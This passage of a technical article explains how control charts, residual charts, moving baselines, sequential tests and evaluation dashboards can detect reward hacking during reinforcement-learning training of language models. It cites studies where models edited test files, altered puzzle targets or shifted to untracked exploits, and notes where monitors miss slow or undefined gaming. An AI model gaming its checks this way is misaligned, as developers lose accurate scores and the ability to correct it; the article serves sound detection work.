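|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000, and a later one exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. A developer could not use such an estimate to certify that an exploit is too rare to matter.

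The reason for the early errors also matters for ordinary exploit-rate charts. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. Most early exploits looked accidental, so openings that deliberately planned an exploit did not reflect how early exploits usually arose. A detector that searches the model's reasoning for bad intentions would miss many of the earliest cases, and one that examines the finished program should do better.

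The trend in the estimates was more promising than their level. The trend over just the first two or three checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of outputs from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from a model that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly distinguished two very different kinds of training. EleutherAI also taught the exploits by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, partly because it was cheaper and more predictable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's earlier trouble getting models to hack through reinforcement learning at all.

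Beigi and colleagues looked for an early indicator of hacking in actual reinforcement learning. They showed each checkpoint the same set of faulty programs that passed a weak set of tests. The model had to determine whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the trick worked. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of their outputs but did well on all three questions hacked in 37% of outputs 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30% of outputs but did poorly on the questions.

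The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. But Beigi and colleagues counted hacking as sustained only when it reached 25% of outputs on two evaluations in a row, and a control chart of the exploit rate would probably signal well before then. No one has tested whether the questions can give an earlier warning than such a chart.

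### Exploits that nobody has defined

An exploit-rate chart shows only the exploits its detector catches. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. A seven-billion-parameter model that had first learned from demonstrations including a few cheats ended up hacking in 96.3% of its attempts, always by changing the test file. A three-billion-parameter model without those demonstrations hacked in 60.7%, always by changing the target number in the puzzle. A chart of edited test files would have stayed at zero for the smaller model.

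Closing a loophole can also push a model toward an exploit the chart doesn't track. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of a model's three known exploits partway through training, the third accounted for 49 to 61% of all outputs within 60 steps, depending on which exploit they left open. On charts of only the two blocked exploits, the repair would have appeared to work.

Correcting the reward may not remove the habit either. When Beigi and colleagues switched the model to a complete set of tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the faulty tests, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A chart is therefore worth continuing after its line has gone flat.

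A defined exploit can still occur at a low rate when a detector finds no cases of it. If a perfect detector finds nothing in $n$ independent outputs, the 95% upper bound on the exploit's rate is about $3/n$. For one batch of 256 outputs, that bound is 1.2%, well above the rates at which the rare words in Prime Intellect's experiment started before they took over. Ten thousand outputs with no detections would lower the bound to 0.03%.

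As with the Evaluator Stress Test, a steady rate of false positives only raises the baseline, but a detector can become less accurate as the model changes. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs penalised or discarded outputs that a monitor flagged. When those runs still ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

Adding detectors covers more exploits but also produces more false alarms. EleutherAI's collection of programming problems has 26 types of exploit. If each had a chart that gave one false alarm every 580 steps, together they would give one about every 22 steps. Wang and colleagues accept that tracking specific features helps with known weaknesses, but consider it unsustainable to chase one symptom of gaming after another.

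Developers therefore also need to read a random sample of successful outputs that no detector has flagged, as the Qwen Team's AI reviewer did. When they find a new exploit, they can run a detector for it over stored outputs from earlier steps. The new chart then has a baseline from the start and may show when the exploit first appeared.

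## Charts for a process that is meant to change

An exploit rate should stay near zero in a clean run, but most other training metrics have no natural baseline. Training is meant to move the average score, so the earlier equation for a stable process becomes $x_t = \mu_t + e_t$, where the average $\mu_t$ and the spread of the errors $e_t$ can both change over time. Statisticians call such a process nonstationary.

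The invented proxy scores from the gap-chart example climb from 50% to 77% over twelve checkpoints. An ordinary individuals chart with the first eight scores as its baseline has an average of 58.3% and control limits of 52.2% and 64.3%. The first and eighth scores fall outside these limits even though both are in the baseline, and so do all four later scores. The developer learns from these six signals only that the score is rising.

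The rise also slows as scores approach a ceiling, so an early slope is a poor guide to later progress. The spread narrows too. On 500 randomly drawn tasks, the binomial standard deviation falls from 2.2 points at a pass rate of 50% to 1.0 at 95%. A drop of five points near the ceiling would therefore be far beyond ordinary scatter, but limits as wide as those set at a 50% pass rate would not flag it.

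Developers sometimes change the measurement as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends permanently dropping any training problem that the model solves in at least 90% of its attempts. The remaining problems are harder on average, so the average training reward can fall while the model improves. The paper also tracks progress on 1,000 held-out problems that stayed the same throughout, and scores on those problems are better to chart.

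### What dependence does to the limits

Each checkpoint also starts from the one before. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain that neighbouring measurements become correlated when someone samples a process faster than the effects of a disturbance wear off. If an update happens to make a model slightly worse at one kind of bug, the next checkpoint will probably still be worse at it. The simplest description of this is the first-order autoregressive model,

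$$x_t - \mu = \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + a_t,$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between neighbouring scores and $a_t$ is the new random part at each step.

As noted earlier, this correlation shrinks moving-range limits to about $\sqrt{1-\phi}$ times their proper width. For normally distributed scores from an unchanged process, the consequences are:

| Correlation between neighbours | Distance of the limits from the average (true standard deviations) | Ordinary points outside the limits |
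|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.27% |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.1 | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.75, the limits are half as wide as they should be. A run with 40 checkpoints would produce about five false signals, probably in clusters.

Quality engineers disagree about how much this matters. SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation* cites Wheeler's view from 1991 that users need not worry until the correlation reaches about 0.80. By the formula above, 18% of ordinary points would fall outside the limits at that level, which is too many to investigate one by one. Engineers in automatic process control instead use the correlation to keep adjusting the process. They assume that known causes are always moving it, which describes training rather well, but they aim to steer the process rather than find out why it moved.

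A simple remedy is to plot fewer points, such as every fifth checkpoint. If the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.75 and fades as the autoregressive model implies, the correlation between checkpoints five apart is only 0.24, and the share of false signals drops to about 0.9%. But a run with 40 checkpoints then has only eight points on its chart.

### Limits around a learning curve

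The centre line can also rise with the scores. A straight line fitted to the first eight proxy scores is $\hat{\mu}_t = 48.1 + 2.26t$, and the scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.88 points. Three-sigma limits therefore lie 2.6 points above and below the line.

| Checkpoint | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score predicted by the line (%) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
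| Proxy score (%) | 69 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Reference score (%) | 58 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

In this example, the trend chart removes the false alarms, but it also gives no signal when the reference score stalls, because gaming keeps the proxy score on its earlier trend. If the model had plateaued at 69% without gaming, its proxy score would have fallen below the lower limit at checkpoint 11 and triggered an alarm.

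The limits should also widen as the line extends beyond the data, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. The correction factor is

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}},$$

where the $t_i$ are the $n$ baseline checkpoints and $\bar{t}$ is their average. At checkpoint 12 the factor is 1.57, which puts the limits about four points from the line.

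A curve that flattens is more realistic. Khatri and colleagues describe the average reward $R_C$ on held-out problems, after an amount $C$ of computing, by

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the amount of computing that yields half the total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the climb. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of the experiments closely predicted the next 8,000. For the largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 100,000. Across three runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way.

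*EdgeBench* (2026) reports similar success with a related curve for five models that learned from their environments while working on 134 tasks. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours of a 12-hour session predicted the average score for the remaining hours with errors of less than one point on a 100-point scale. These errors are more informative than the reported $R^2$ values of 0.997 or more, since almost any smooth curve has a high $R^2$ on data that rise steeply. Individual tasks would be less predictable than the average.

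These forecasts need data from beyond the early climb. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to $(A-R_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$, so the data determine the ratio $(A-R_0)/C_{\text{mid}}^B$ but not the ceiling $A$. A run heading for 60% and one heading for 90% can begin on nearly the same curve. Refitting the curve at every checkpoint doesn't solve this, because any gamed scores then influence the forecast for later scores.

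### Charts of prediction errors

In 1988 Alwan and Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model and charting its residuals. For the autoregressive model above, the residual is

$$e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t, \qquad \hat{x}_t = \mu + \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu).$$

If the model is right, the residuals of an unchanged process are independent and ordinary control limits apply. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* demonstrates the method on 100 measurements of a chemical process. An ordinary chart of these measurements signals too often, but the residual chart shows the process in control.

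Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend fitting the model to the first part of the baseline and calculating the limits from its errors on the rest, because a model's errors tend to be smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. With 20 checkpoints for each part, monitoring could begin only at checkpoint 41.

A residual chart can also become less sensitive to a change soon after it happens. If the score jumps by $\tau$ and stays there, the first residual averages $\tau$. Later predictions take the higher scores into account, so later residuals average only $(1-\phi)\tau$, which is a quarter of the jump when $\phi = 0.75$. With that $\phi$ and a jump of two standard deviations of the score, a three-sigma chart has a 51% chance of signalling at the first point. If it doesn't, it takes another 80 points on average to signal.

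A CUSUM of the residuals adds up the small remaining shifts and, at the usual settings, would signal after about 17 points. Larsen and colleagues instead search a moving window for a large error followed by a series of smaller ones. In their simulations, this method detected changes about as well as a CUSUM but more often identified where the change began. Knowing where it began would help a developer choose which checkpoints to inspect.

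The signal fades only if the disturbance is added to the score from outside the process. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation*, a study of when to chart residuals rather than the original data, points out that in many industrial processes a disturbance passes through the same inertia as ordinary variation. If such a disturbance adds $\delta$ at every step, each residual stays $\delta$ too high and the score gradually climbs by $\delta/(1-\phi)$, or $4\delta$ when $\phi = 0.75$. A shortcut that training reinforces step by step probably acts more like this, whereas a more lenient grader would raise all scores at once. Residual charts may therefore suit gradual gaming better than their reputation suggests, provided the time-series model was fitted to clean data and stays fixed.

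### Moving the baseline along with the scores

A developer can compare each score with the most recent ones, for example the previous 20, instead of modelling the learning curve. This comparison requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, and the limits adjust automatically when progress slows.

But a moving baseline also absorbs slow changes that the developer wants to know about. Suppose gaming raises the score by 0.05 standard deviations at every step. The average of the last 20 points corresponds to the level 10.5 steps earlier, so each new point lies only about half a standard deviation above it:

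| Steps since the drift began | 20 | 60 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a fixed baseline (standard deviations) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Average distance from the 20-point moving baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Over those 200 steps, a three-sigma chart with independent noise and a moving baseline would give between one and two signals on average, compared with 0.7 if nothing had changed. Few developers would conclude from so small a difference that the process had moved ten standard deviations. A sudden jump stands out at first, but after 20 points the whole window lies at the new level, so the chart stops signaling the jump.

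A longer window detects slower drifts but adapts less well to real learning. Including all earlier points in the baseline doesn't help catch a steady drift if the limits use the overall standard deviation of those points, because the drift inflates that too. Ignoring noise, the newest point is only about 1.7 standard deviations from the average of all earlier ones, however long the drift continues.

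Regulators of medical software face a similar problem when manufacturers keep updating their products. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer whose successive versions were each acceptable compared with the one before but gradually became worse. A policy that compared each new version only with the last approved one allowed quality to decline, while policies that required comparison with every previously approved version kept the decline under control. A developer who moves a baseline can likewise keep comparing new checkpoints with the old baselines.

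Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, repeats four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical. Does the process now behave differently? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Does everyone intend and expect it to continue? New limits are justified only if all four answers are yes, and if the reason is unknown, Wheeler advises looking for it first. A moving baseline updates at every step without anyone answering these questions. In training, the question about the reason is usually the hardest, since a higher score always looks desirable.

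### An experiment with groups of AI agents

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested fixed and moving baselines in simulations of small groups of AI agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time, such as the day's weather. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, the same as guessing. Agents that kept learning did much better, but the group's behaviour never stabilised.

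The study reduced the similarities between all the agents' answers to one number per time step and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the points drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated false alarms. With a moving baseline of 200 steps, the points mostly stayed inside the limits.

In other simulations, one agent began to give useless answers. The chart with the moving baseline signalled when this change was abrupt. When the change was gradual, the limits drifted with the group's behaviour and most points stayed inside them, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level.

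Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a monitor with a moving baseline can miss a harmful change that happens slowly enough. Switching to a CUSUM does not remove the problem if its baseline still comes from recent data. They conjecture that no monitor can detect every harmful change without also flagging some legitimate learning.

The proof covers moving baselines, but the claim about all monitors remains a conjecture. The proof also assumes that readings from an undisturbed group are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge was not true even in their own simulations. They studied groups of agents with fixed language models and changing memories, not training runs. In an ordinary training run, the speed at which a shortcut spreads depends on how fast the reward strengthens it, not on an adversary. A moving baseline could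 catch the fastest cases, such as the rewarded word that spread to half of all outputs in about 20 steps. The calculation for the 20-point window still applies to slow cases, whatever their cause.

### Comparison with earlier runs

A developer who has already trained several models with the same recipe can compare the new run with the old ones at the same training step. If $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the average and standard deviation of $n$ earlier runs at step $t$, the limits are

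$$m_t \pm c_n\, s_t \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

The multiplier $c_n$ is larger than three because a standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is imprecise. For normally distributed scores and the usual false-alarm rate, it is 6.6 with five earlier runs and 3.4 with twenty. If the scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the limits are 7.3 points from the average with five runs and 3.5 with twenty.

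This chart needs no formula for the learning curve, and a slow drift can't shift the baseline because the earlier runs are finished. But if the earlier runs contained the same gaming, the gamed curve becomes the standard, and a run without gaming may look like a failure. A run that learns faster can also cause a signal. If the average rises by one point every ten steps, a run that is 40 steps ahead scores four points above it. Matching the runs by compute helps if they used different batch sizes, but not if one learned sooner. The same exploit can also become dominant at very different steps in runs of the same recipe. The comparison therefore works better for a gap or an exploit rate than for the score, because both should stay low in every clean run.

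### When the gap drifts for innocent reasons

The difference between proxy score and reference score removes real learning only if both respond to it equally. Suppose that in honest training $P_t = a + bR_t$. The gap is then

$$P_t - R_t = a + (b-1)R_t.$$

If the training judge's score rises by 1.2 points for every point on the reference, a real gain of 20 points on the reference widens the gap by four points. The upper limit in the earlier gap-chart example was 3.4 points above the average gap, so this increase would be enough to cross it.

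A gap can also open because a skill doesn't carry over. In runs with smaller batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on held-out problems from the training collection keep rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled early. A chart of the gap between those scores would have signalled, even though weak generalisation explains the gap without any gaming.

A developer can correct for unequal responses by estimating $a$ and $b$ from clean checkpoints and charting $P_t - (a + bR_t)$. The estimates must come from a period when both scores rose, since a plateau contains almost no information about $b$. Noise in the reference score biases the estimate of $b$ towards zero, which would leave some real capability gains in the plotted difference.

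The grader may also change, especially if it is a commercial model that its provider updates. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes this from a change in the product under test by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human scores. The current grader rescores these answers at regular intervals. The answers never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the method correctly attributed the shift to the grader in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

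In a training run, anchors can rule out an updated grader as the cause of a change in scores, but they can't rule out gaming. The grader may score the old answers as before while overrating a style the model has just learned. Adding recent answers with expert scores to the anchors would cover that style, but the enlarged set needs its own baseline.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

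Every look at a chart adds another chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any fixed-sample test will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it on a stable model. The three-sigma chart has a 24% chance of a false alarm within 100 ordinary points and a 93% chance within 1,000. When Li reran a conventional test at the 5% level after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

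Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose that at baseline the training judge passes 10% of answers that an independent grader rejects. Let $g_i = 1$ when this happens and 0 otherwise. Starting with an imaginary stake of 1, the test computes

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[1 + \lambda\,(g_i - 0.1)\big].$$

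With $\lambda = 2$, each such disagreement multiplies the stake by 2.8 and every other answer multiplies it by 0.8. At the baseline rate the average factor is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the stake in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely during the whole run.

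If the rate of disagreement rises to 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 answers. But after 100 ordinary answers, the stake has typically shrunk to less than one ten-thousandth, and detecting the same change takes about 84 more answers. Resetting the stake whenever it gets too low makes detection fast again, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole run.

The guarantee protects against repeated checking, but not against a badly chosen hypothesis. Any successful training run will refute the hypothesis that the average score has not changed, so the alarm will be correct but useless. The hypothesis has to allow for learning, for example by stating that the rate of disagreement never exceeds 10%. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) monitors models that keep updating after release by tracking losses across the whole sequence of updated models, instead of assuming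 a single fixed model.

Dependence can also break the guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, examined forecasting systems that monitored the same errors they used to update themselves. Their test assumed exchangeable scores, meaning every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to grade them. In a simulation where nothing harmful happened, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59. Successive checkpoints tested on a fixed set of tasks overlap in a different way, but their scores are not exchangeable either, because later ones tend to be higher.

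Han and colleagues also found that the updating part of the system adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer revealed the change. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring released language models with sequential tests of this general kind. The user reduces each interaction to a score $Z_t$, such as a measure of accuracy or safety, and the alarm time is

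$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\ldots,Z_t) > b\},$$

the first time that a statistic $W_t$ based on all the scores so far exceeds a threshold $b$. Xie suggests that the relevant change for language models may be one in the distribution of the next score given the past. This definition would suit training, because a rise that follows from the learning curve so far would not count as a change. It still requires a good model of the expected curve, and Xie's article is a proposal without experiments.

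### What outside information could loosen the trade-off?

Helm and colleagues' monitors use only the agents' answers to a set of questions. They expect monitors that also have access to a model's internal activity, reasoning or tool use to face the same trade-off, but they leave the question open. Extra data from the same run will help only if learning and gaming affect that data differently. Otherwise, the earlier argument about two runs with identical curves also applies to the larger set of data.

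A record of planned changes takes almost no effort to keep. If a developer switched to harder tasks at step 300, a drop in reward at that step has a known reason, and a new baseline may be justified under Regier's questions. *WATCH* (2025) uses a related idea in a statistical monitor that adapts to mild changes the user anticipates and signals when the data depart from them. The user still has to decide in advance which changes count as harmless.

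The developer can also evaluate a frozen checkpoint alongside every new one. Because the frozen checkpoint no longer learns, any change in its score beyond noise must come from the questions, the grader or the testing environment.

Slow gaming leaves time for such checks. A drift of 0.05 standard deviations per step would raise the pass rate by 5.3 points in 60 steps, given the 1.8-point standard deviation from the first invented example. A developer could use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and, every 60 steps, run the current and original checkpoints on the same 500 fresh tasks. If the two checkpoints differed on 45 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish a real gain of five points from none.

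## Control charts on an evaluation dashboard

During a training run these charts are most useful side by side, because a pattern across several of them narrows down the cause better than any single one. If the proxy score jumps and the score of a frozen checkpoint jumps with it, the grader has probably changed. If the frozen checkpoint stays where it was while the gap between proxy and reference widens, the developer should look at what the model has learned. An evaluation dashboard is a page that shows all of a run's charts on one time axis. For the bug-repairing model it might contain these:

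| Series | Written definition | Baseline | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Share of training attempts at each step that pass the visible tests | Learning curve from earlier runs | Context |
| Reference score | Share of 500 held-out bugs that the model repairs in one attempt, according to hidden tests | Earlier runs at the same step | Alarm |
| Gap | Pass rate on visible tests minus pass rate on hidden tests, for the same 500 attempts | First 20 checkpoints | Alarm |
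| Exploit rate | Share of training attempts that edit a test file or read the version history | 10,000 attempts by the starting model | Alarm |
| Frozen checkpoint | The starting model's score on the same 500 bugs, measured again each time | Its first 20 evaluations | Alarm |
| Output length | Median number of tokens per attempt | First 20 checkpoints | Context |
| Failed sessions | Share of attempts that end in a timeout or server error | Earlier runs | Context |

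Each graph should have a shaded baseline and a vertical line at each deliberate change to the run. The proxy score is only context, because it changes in every healthy run and gaming can keep it on its usual trend.

Output length is a covariate, tracked to help explain the other metrics rather than as something to improve. If a gap opens while answers double in length, the judge may be scoring long answers too generously. Length can also explain a drop in scores, because if the evaluation cuts answers off at a fixed number of tokens, a model that starts writing more will fail more tasks even though it is no less capable.

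Many dashboards colour each number green or red according to whether it meets a target. Lean Blog's *Why Red-Green Charts Mislead Leaders* gives a hypothetical example in which managers do this with a weekly satisfaction score and a target of 80. They praise the staff after a green week, scold them after a red one and eventually put a supervisor on an improvement plan. The scores came from a random number generator with an average of 78, and only six of the first 20 met the target. On a control chart, all 20 lay within the limits of about 65 and 90.

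Each number must be stored with a written definition. Engineers at the software company EPAM Systems learned this while building a system that tests language models on business tasks, such as converting Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which records each score with the quantity measured, its source, the number of samples, the denominator, the requested model and the time. One record passed the automatic check even though its denominator field contained only blank spaces, so the software now checks the content of that field.

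Grynets and colleagues also score an agent that does nothing before they trust any metric. An empty migration beat their real agent on every headline metric they had published by then. One of those metrics compared the converted code's output with Oracle's output, and two empty outputs counted as identical. The same check for the bug-repairing model is to submit an unchanged program and confirm that it scores close to zero.

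### Eleven false alarms in an ordinary run

A team that tracks 20 benchmarks and plots two quantities for each already has 40 charts. Over 100 checkpoints, with three-sigma limits and nothing wrong, the expected number of false alarms is

$$40 \times 100 \times 0.0027 = 10.8.$$

If the charts are independent, about one checkpoint in ten has at least one false alarm. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, which compares five common methods for monitoring the data that deployed models receive, warns that this accumulation of false alarms leads to alarm fatigue.

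The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5%, each of the 4,000 points may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.00125%, which puts the limits 4.37 standard deviations from the average. The comparison found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect. The cost is easy to calculate for normally distributed, independent charts:

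| Alarm rule | False alarms per run | Average checkpoints to detect a three-sigma jump on one chart | The same jump on two charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits on all 40 charts | 10.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.66-sigma limits on all 40 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 4.37-sigma limits on all 40 | 0.05 | 12 | 6 |
| Any two of the 40 beyond three sigma at once | 0.5 | 19 | 3.3 |
| One multivariate chart of all 40 | 0.27 | 25 | 6 |
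| Three-sigma limits on four chosen charts | 1.1 | 2.0 if it is one of the four | 1.3 if both are among the four |

Requiring two charts to agree works well when a change affects both and the charts don't share noise. A gap chart and a reference chart share noise, because a reference score that is low by chance also widens the gap. If proxy and reference have equal, independent noise, both charts give a false alarm at the same checkpoint about once in 2,100 checkpoints, 65 times as often as two unrelated charts would. A gap chart pairs better with an exploit detector that checks the commands in each session.

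A multivariate chart combines several quantities into one number that allows for their usual correlations. The standard version, Hotelling's $T^2$, simplifies for two quantities to

$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from the two averages in standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the quantities. Suppose two judges normally rise and fall together, with $\rho = 0.9$. If both are two standard deviations high, $T^2$ is 4.2, well below the limit of 11.8. If one is two high and the other two low, it is 80, although neither judge's own chart would signal. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a manual for monitoring software, makes the same point about tests that look at one feature at a time. It adds that corrections for multiple tests become stricter than necessary when the features are correlated.

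A multivariate chart works badly with 40 quantities because a jump in one has to stand out against the noise of the other 39. The calculation is also impossible with fewer than 41 baseline checkpoints. Multivariate charts are better suited to two or three quantities with a well-known relationship.

Raising alarms on only four charts, chosen in advance, gives about as many false alarms as 3.66-sigma limits on all 40 and detects a jump on those four twice as fast. The other 36 stay on the dashboard for people to check after an alarm. Changes that appear only on those 36 will go unnoticed until someone looks, so the choice of four matters more than the exact width of the limits.

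Benchmarks of the same kind can also share a chart. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed three tests for deciding whether a compressed model is worse than the original. All three look only at the questions on which the two models' results differ. The pooled test adds these up across benchmarks and works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant fall, then simulates how large the worst fall would be by chance, and suits damage confined to one benchmark. Fisher's method lies between them. It combines the p-values of $T$ independent benchmarks as

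$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i.$$

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. If five benchmarks each have a p-value of 0.10, none looks unusual on its own, and the chance that the smallest of five would be that low is 41%. But Fisher's method combines the five into a single p-value of 0.011. Kübler and colleagues test only for falls, so a developer worried about suspicious rises has to reverse the direction of the test.

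### When the measuring instrument changes

A score depends on the prompt, the judge, the test set and the scoring script as well as the model, and a change to any of them can push a point outside the control limits. For example, if a model passes 315 of 500 tasks and the developer removes 100 easy ones that it always passes, the pass rate falls from 63% to 54%.

AI Stupid Level, a commercial site that retests deployed models on a fixed schedule, describes subtler cases in *How we test AI models and detect drift*. Until September 2026, its tool-use test returned the result of each command as ordinary chat text. Some models repeated commands as if they had not run, so part of the score reflected the transcript format. The site also used to adjust its scores with a curve, which it removed after two identical rounds of testing showed that the curve, not the models, was causing large swings.

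Software and hardware can change a model's score even when the test stays the same. Kübler and colleagues reran one model on 25,282 questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4 to 2.8% flipped. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the flips went both ways. But on a test of only 500 questions, flips at those rates would give the difference between two scores a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. A compressed 70-billion-parameter model did much worse, scoring 17.7% where the original scored 57.2%. A spot check with different software showed a far smaller loss, so Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software.

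When a developer changes the instrument on purpose, scoring two checkpoints with both versions separates its effect from the model's. In this invented example, a new scoring script arrives between two checkpoints:

| | Old script (%) | New script (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 20 | 62 | 69 |
| Checkpoint 21 | 63 | 70 |

The chart would show a jump from 62% to 70%, with seven points due to the script and one to the model. The developer should rescore the saved checkpoints rather than subtract seven points from every later score, because a change to the evaluation can affect models differently. Grynets and colleagues found that one rewritten prompt raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third.

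Unplanned changes are harder to notice. AI Stupid Level attaches to every score a fingerprint computed from all the prompts, tests and checks behind it, and restarts its detectors when the tests change. A training team can do the same and include the versions of the judge and the serving software in the fingerprint. The fingerprint won't change when a provider updates a commercial judge without notice, so the dashboard also needs the frozen checkpoint.

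### Amazon's weekly review and a public tracker

Amazon's leaders review 400 to 500 metrics in 60 to 90 minutes every week, according to Commoncog. When a metric is within its normal variation, its owner says there is "nothing to see here" and the meeting moves on. Unusual variation needs an explanation. If every metric had three-sigma limits, chance alone would produce about one false alarm per meeting, which is tolerable when the person who knows the metric is in the room.

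Amazon's weekly review separates output metrics, such as sales, from input metrics, which teams can control directly. Teams have targets for the inputs, and attendees check each week whether those inputs still affect the outputs. Amazon drops an input metric when it no longer does, as happened with the number of new product pages. In a training run, the proxy score resembles an input metric and the reference score resembles an output metric, so a widening gap between them would be a reason to replace the reward, not just monitor it.

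Amazon's Finance department certifies the figures and may investigate any of them. Amazon's leaders wanted Finance to have "no skin in the game". Metric owners and Finance also run separate audits, because they assume that any measure will drift unless someone checks it independently. An AI developer could likewise put people whose success does not depend on the training run in charge of the reference tests. Commoncog's writer had worked for one of the former Amazon executives whose book describes the review, so the account is sympathetic. It also gives no figures for how often the review missed a problem or raised a false alarm.

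AI Stupid Level does publish such measurements. Its main detector is the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM that replaces the fixed baseline with the average $\bar{x}_t$ of all scores since the last reset:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\bar{x}_t - x_t - \delta).$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the allowance $\delta$ is 0.01. The detector signals when $m_t$ rises more than 0.30 above its lowest value so far. A lasting fall of five points adds about 0.04 a day at first, so it should take roughly eight days to detect. The site tested its detector by adding falls of known size to simulated scores:

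| Day-to-day standard deviation | Three-point fall detected within 30 days | Five-point fall detected within 30 days | False alarms per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% | 100% | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% | 100% | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% | 98% | One in about 180 days |

The tool-use scores were noisy enough that this rule would have caused about two false alarms a month across all the models, so the tool-use test has a stricter rule. The site had not tested its earlier alarms this way. In September 2026 it withdrew 492 past incidents, most of them from an hourly check that had reported any 10% fall in a daily average without testing whether chance could explain it.

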